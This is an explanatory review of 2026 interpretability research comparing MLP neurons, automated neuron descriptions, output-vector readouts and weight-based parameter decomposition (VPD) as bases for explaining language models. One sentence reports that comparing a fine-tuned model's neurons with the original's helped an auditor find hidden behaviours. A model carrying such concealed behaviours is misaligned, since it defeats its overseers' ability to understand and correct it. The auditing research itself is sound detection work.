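Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this model, a router chooses some of each MLP block's experts for each token, and a shared expert always runs. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

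Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason to train an SAE before studying a model. They use gradients to trace circuits made of neurons.

However, a small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

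| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the neurons that run, but ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

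This means that understanding single neurons doesn't lead directly to a short explanation of a prediction. It doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has one job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons that are all easy to understand.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the tokens explains much of the selectivity in those models. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

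### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by its place in a circuit. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Under this definition, a neuron with one mode can still respond to passages on different subjects, provided it does the same thing in each. That seems right for explaining a mechanism. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

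They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing.

In a second, more demanding test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers inserted these estimates in place of the strong activations they had removed. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So the descriptions capture much of what matters to later layers, at least when the neuron is strongly active. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

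The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) weighs these results against an original aim of the field, to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description can be accurate on ordinary text yet omit a rare mode that matters for such behaviour, and the omission would barely change the average loss. Tigges and colleagues partly address this by having agents write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions extend to extreme cases of a neuron's known function, but it is less useful for discovering an unknown one.

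### Reading a neuron by its output

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time, because its output vector v is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore used the J-lens to read which words each neuron's output promotes. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

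One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The sign of the activation also matters, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds a multiple of −v, so the words that v promotes would be misleading.

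Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. If a neuron's output vector promoted both "cat" and "car", it would add both whenever the neuron was active, so this is a fair test of whether outputs are mixed, but it doesn't test whether the neuron responds to unrelated inputs, the original meaning of polysemanticity. The J-lens can also miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

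They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This follows partly from the architecture. Updates stay in the residual stream by default, so the layers after 20 receive the same vector whether layer 10 or layer 20 added it. But the finding also suggests that the layers in between don't usually change the vector's effect much. It is compatible with earlier evidence that representations change with depth, because the total vector for a concept can change as more neurons contribute to it.

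Facts also seemed hard to explain in terms of neurons, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store more facts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each fact, without any neuron representing unrelated concepts. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,000, although many of these combinations would overlap too much to be useful.

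Neurons also performed reasonably well in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

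### Splitting the weights

Neurons exist only in MLP blocks, so they can't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens. Parameter decomposition covers both MLP and attention blocks by splitting their weight matrices into parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts must add up to the original weights, each part should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

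Splitting the weights into parts avoids the double counting that can occur when splitting activations. Suppose a model stores each city as a combination of attributes such as size and climate. One circuit reads the direction for "Paris", and another reads the direction for "large". Both directions matter, but adding a "Paris" vector to the vectors for its attributes would count the same content twice. If the weights are split instead, one part can read "Paris" and another can read "large" from the same activation.

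Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small language model with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent, which reads along v_c and writes along u_c. Unlike singular vectors, these vectors need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

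A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from g = 0 (unnecessary) to g = 1 (essential). VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. An essential subcomponent always stays on, while an unnecessary one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The training objective has five terms:

- the KL divergence from the original output under random masks
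- the same divergence under adversarial masks, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible
- the sum of g^p over all subcomponents and tokens, for some power p above 0, which rewards using few of them
- a penalty on subcomponents that many tokens need
- the size of Δ.

The adversarial masks rule out parts that cancel each other out. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 1, and a decomposition splits this weight into 1, 5 and −5. Switching off both 5 and −5 leaves the output unchanged, so they could be judged unnecessary. But an adversary would find the mask that switches off only −5, which multiplies the input by 6.

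The fourth term separates jobs that happen to share a subcomponent. For a subcomponent that n tokens fully need, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If one subcomponent does two jobs, each on a separate set of 100 tokens, this quantity is about 1,530. If two subcomponents do one job each, the total is about 1,332, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. Splitting jobs that the model always does together does not lower it.

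### How much of the model does the decomposition recover?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. Each token needed 205 on average. The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on and Δ removed. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model reached the same loss.

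| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that the method marks as necessary therefore give a model about as good as the original was 12% of the way through training. This still compares well with an earlier SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% even though it replaced only one layer. On the same scale, the 2.9% rise in the neuron study looks larger. In this small model, it would mean a loss of 2.79, which corresponds to between 27% and 82% of the training compute.

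The decomposition is also vulnerable to stronger attacks. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25 nats after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents do affect the output.

When VPD and transcoders each replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, but training both methods on matching objectives removed this advantage. The methods differed more clearly when given more capacity. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features, often by dividing old ones into narrower versions. VPD kept 6,500–7,000 subcomponents in regular use when its capacity grew eightfold, which suggests that the number reflects something about the model.

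Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, takes the number of subcomponents as evidence against superposition in neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 subcomponents across all its attention and MLP matrices. In the second layer, the two MLP matrices have only 462 subcomponents for 3,072 neurons. If each neuron had several unrelated functions, we might expect more subcomponents than neurons. But the decomposition doesn't recover all of the model's performance, and it could be missing rare functions, which superposition can store with the least interference.

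Weight subcomponents can break down attention scores, which neurons can't do. The attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, just as it was a sum over pairs of features. The second layer has only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. One pair combines a key subcomponent for "it" with a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is", so it detects phrases like "it is".

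Another pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, so studying each head separately would split one mechanism into pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most others had little effect. They also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

### Neurons are directions too

Neurons and subcomponents are closer than they look. If e_i is the axis of neuron i and v_i its output vector, the second matrix of an MLP block is

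W_out = Σ_i v_i e_iᵀ.

This is a sum of the kind that VPD produces, with one part per neuron. The disagreement is about whether neurons are the best parts or whether a mechanism uses a combination of them. For MLP blocks in large models, the evidence for neurons is currently stronger, because researchers have tested them in a model about 500 times the size of the one that VPD decomposed. For attention, the choice is between parts of the weights and pairs of features.

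Both approaches still need the geometry of the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method, h + α · ReLU(w · h + c) · v, has the form of one extra neuron, where w reads from the stream and v writes to it. The architecture determines which vector v a researcher should examine, but not what v means. To find that one neuron promotes "John", Shone and Dunlap had to compare its output with the directions that later layers turn into words. Their account of neurons therefore shares the J-lens's weaknesses, including its noisy readouts in early layers.
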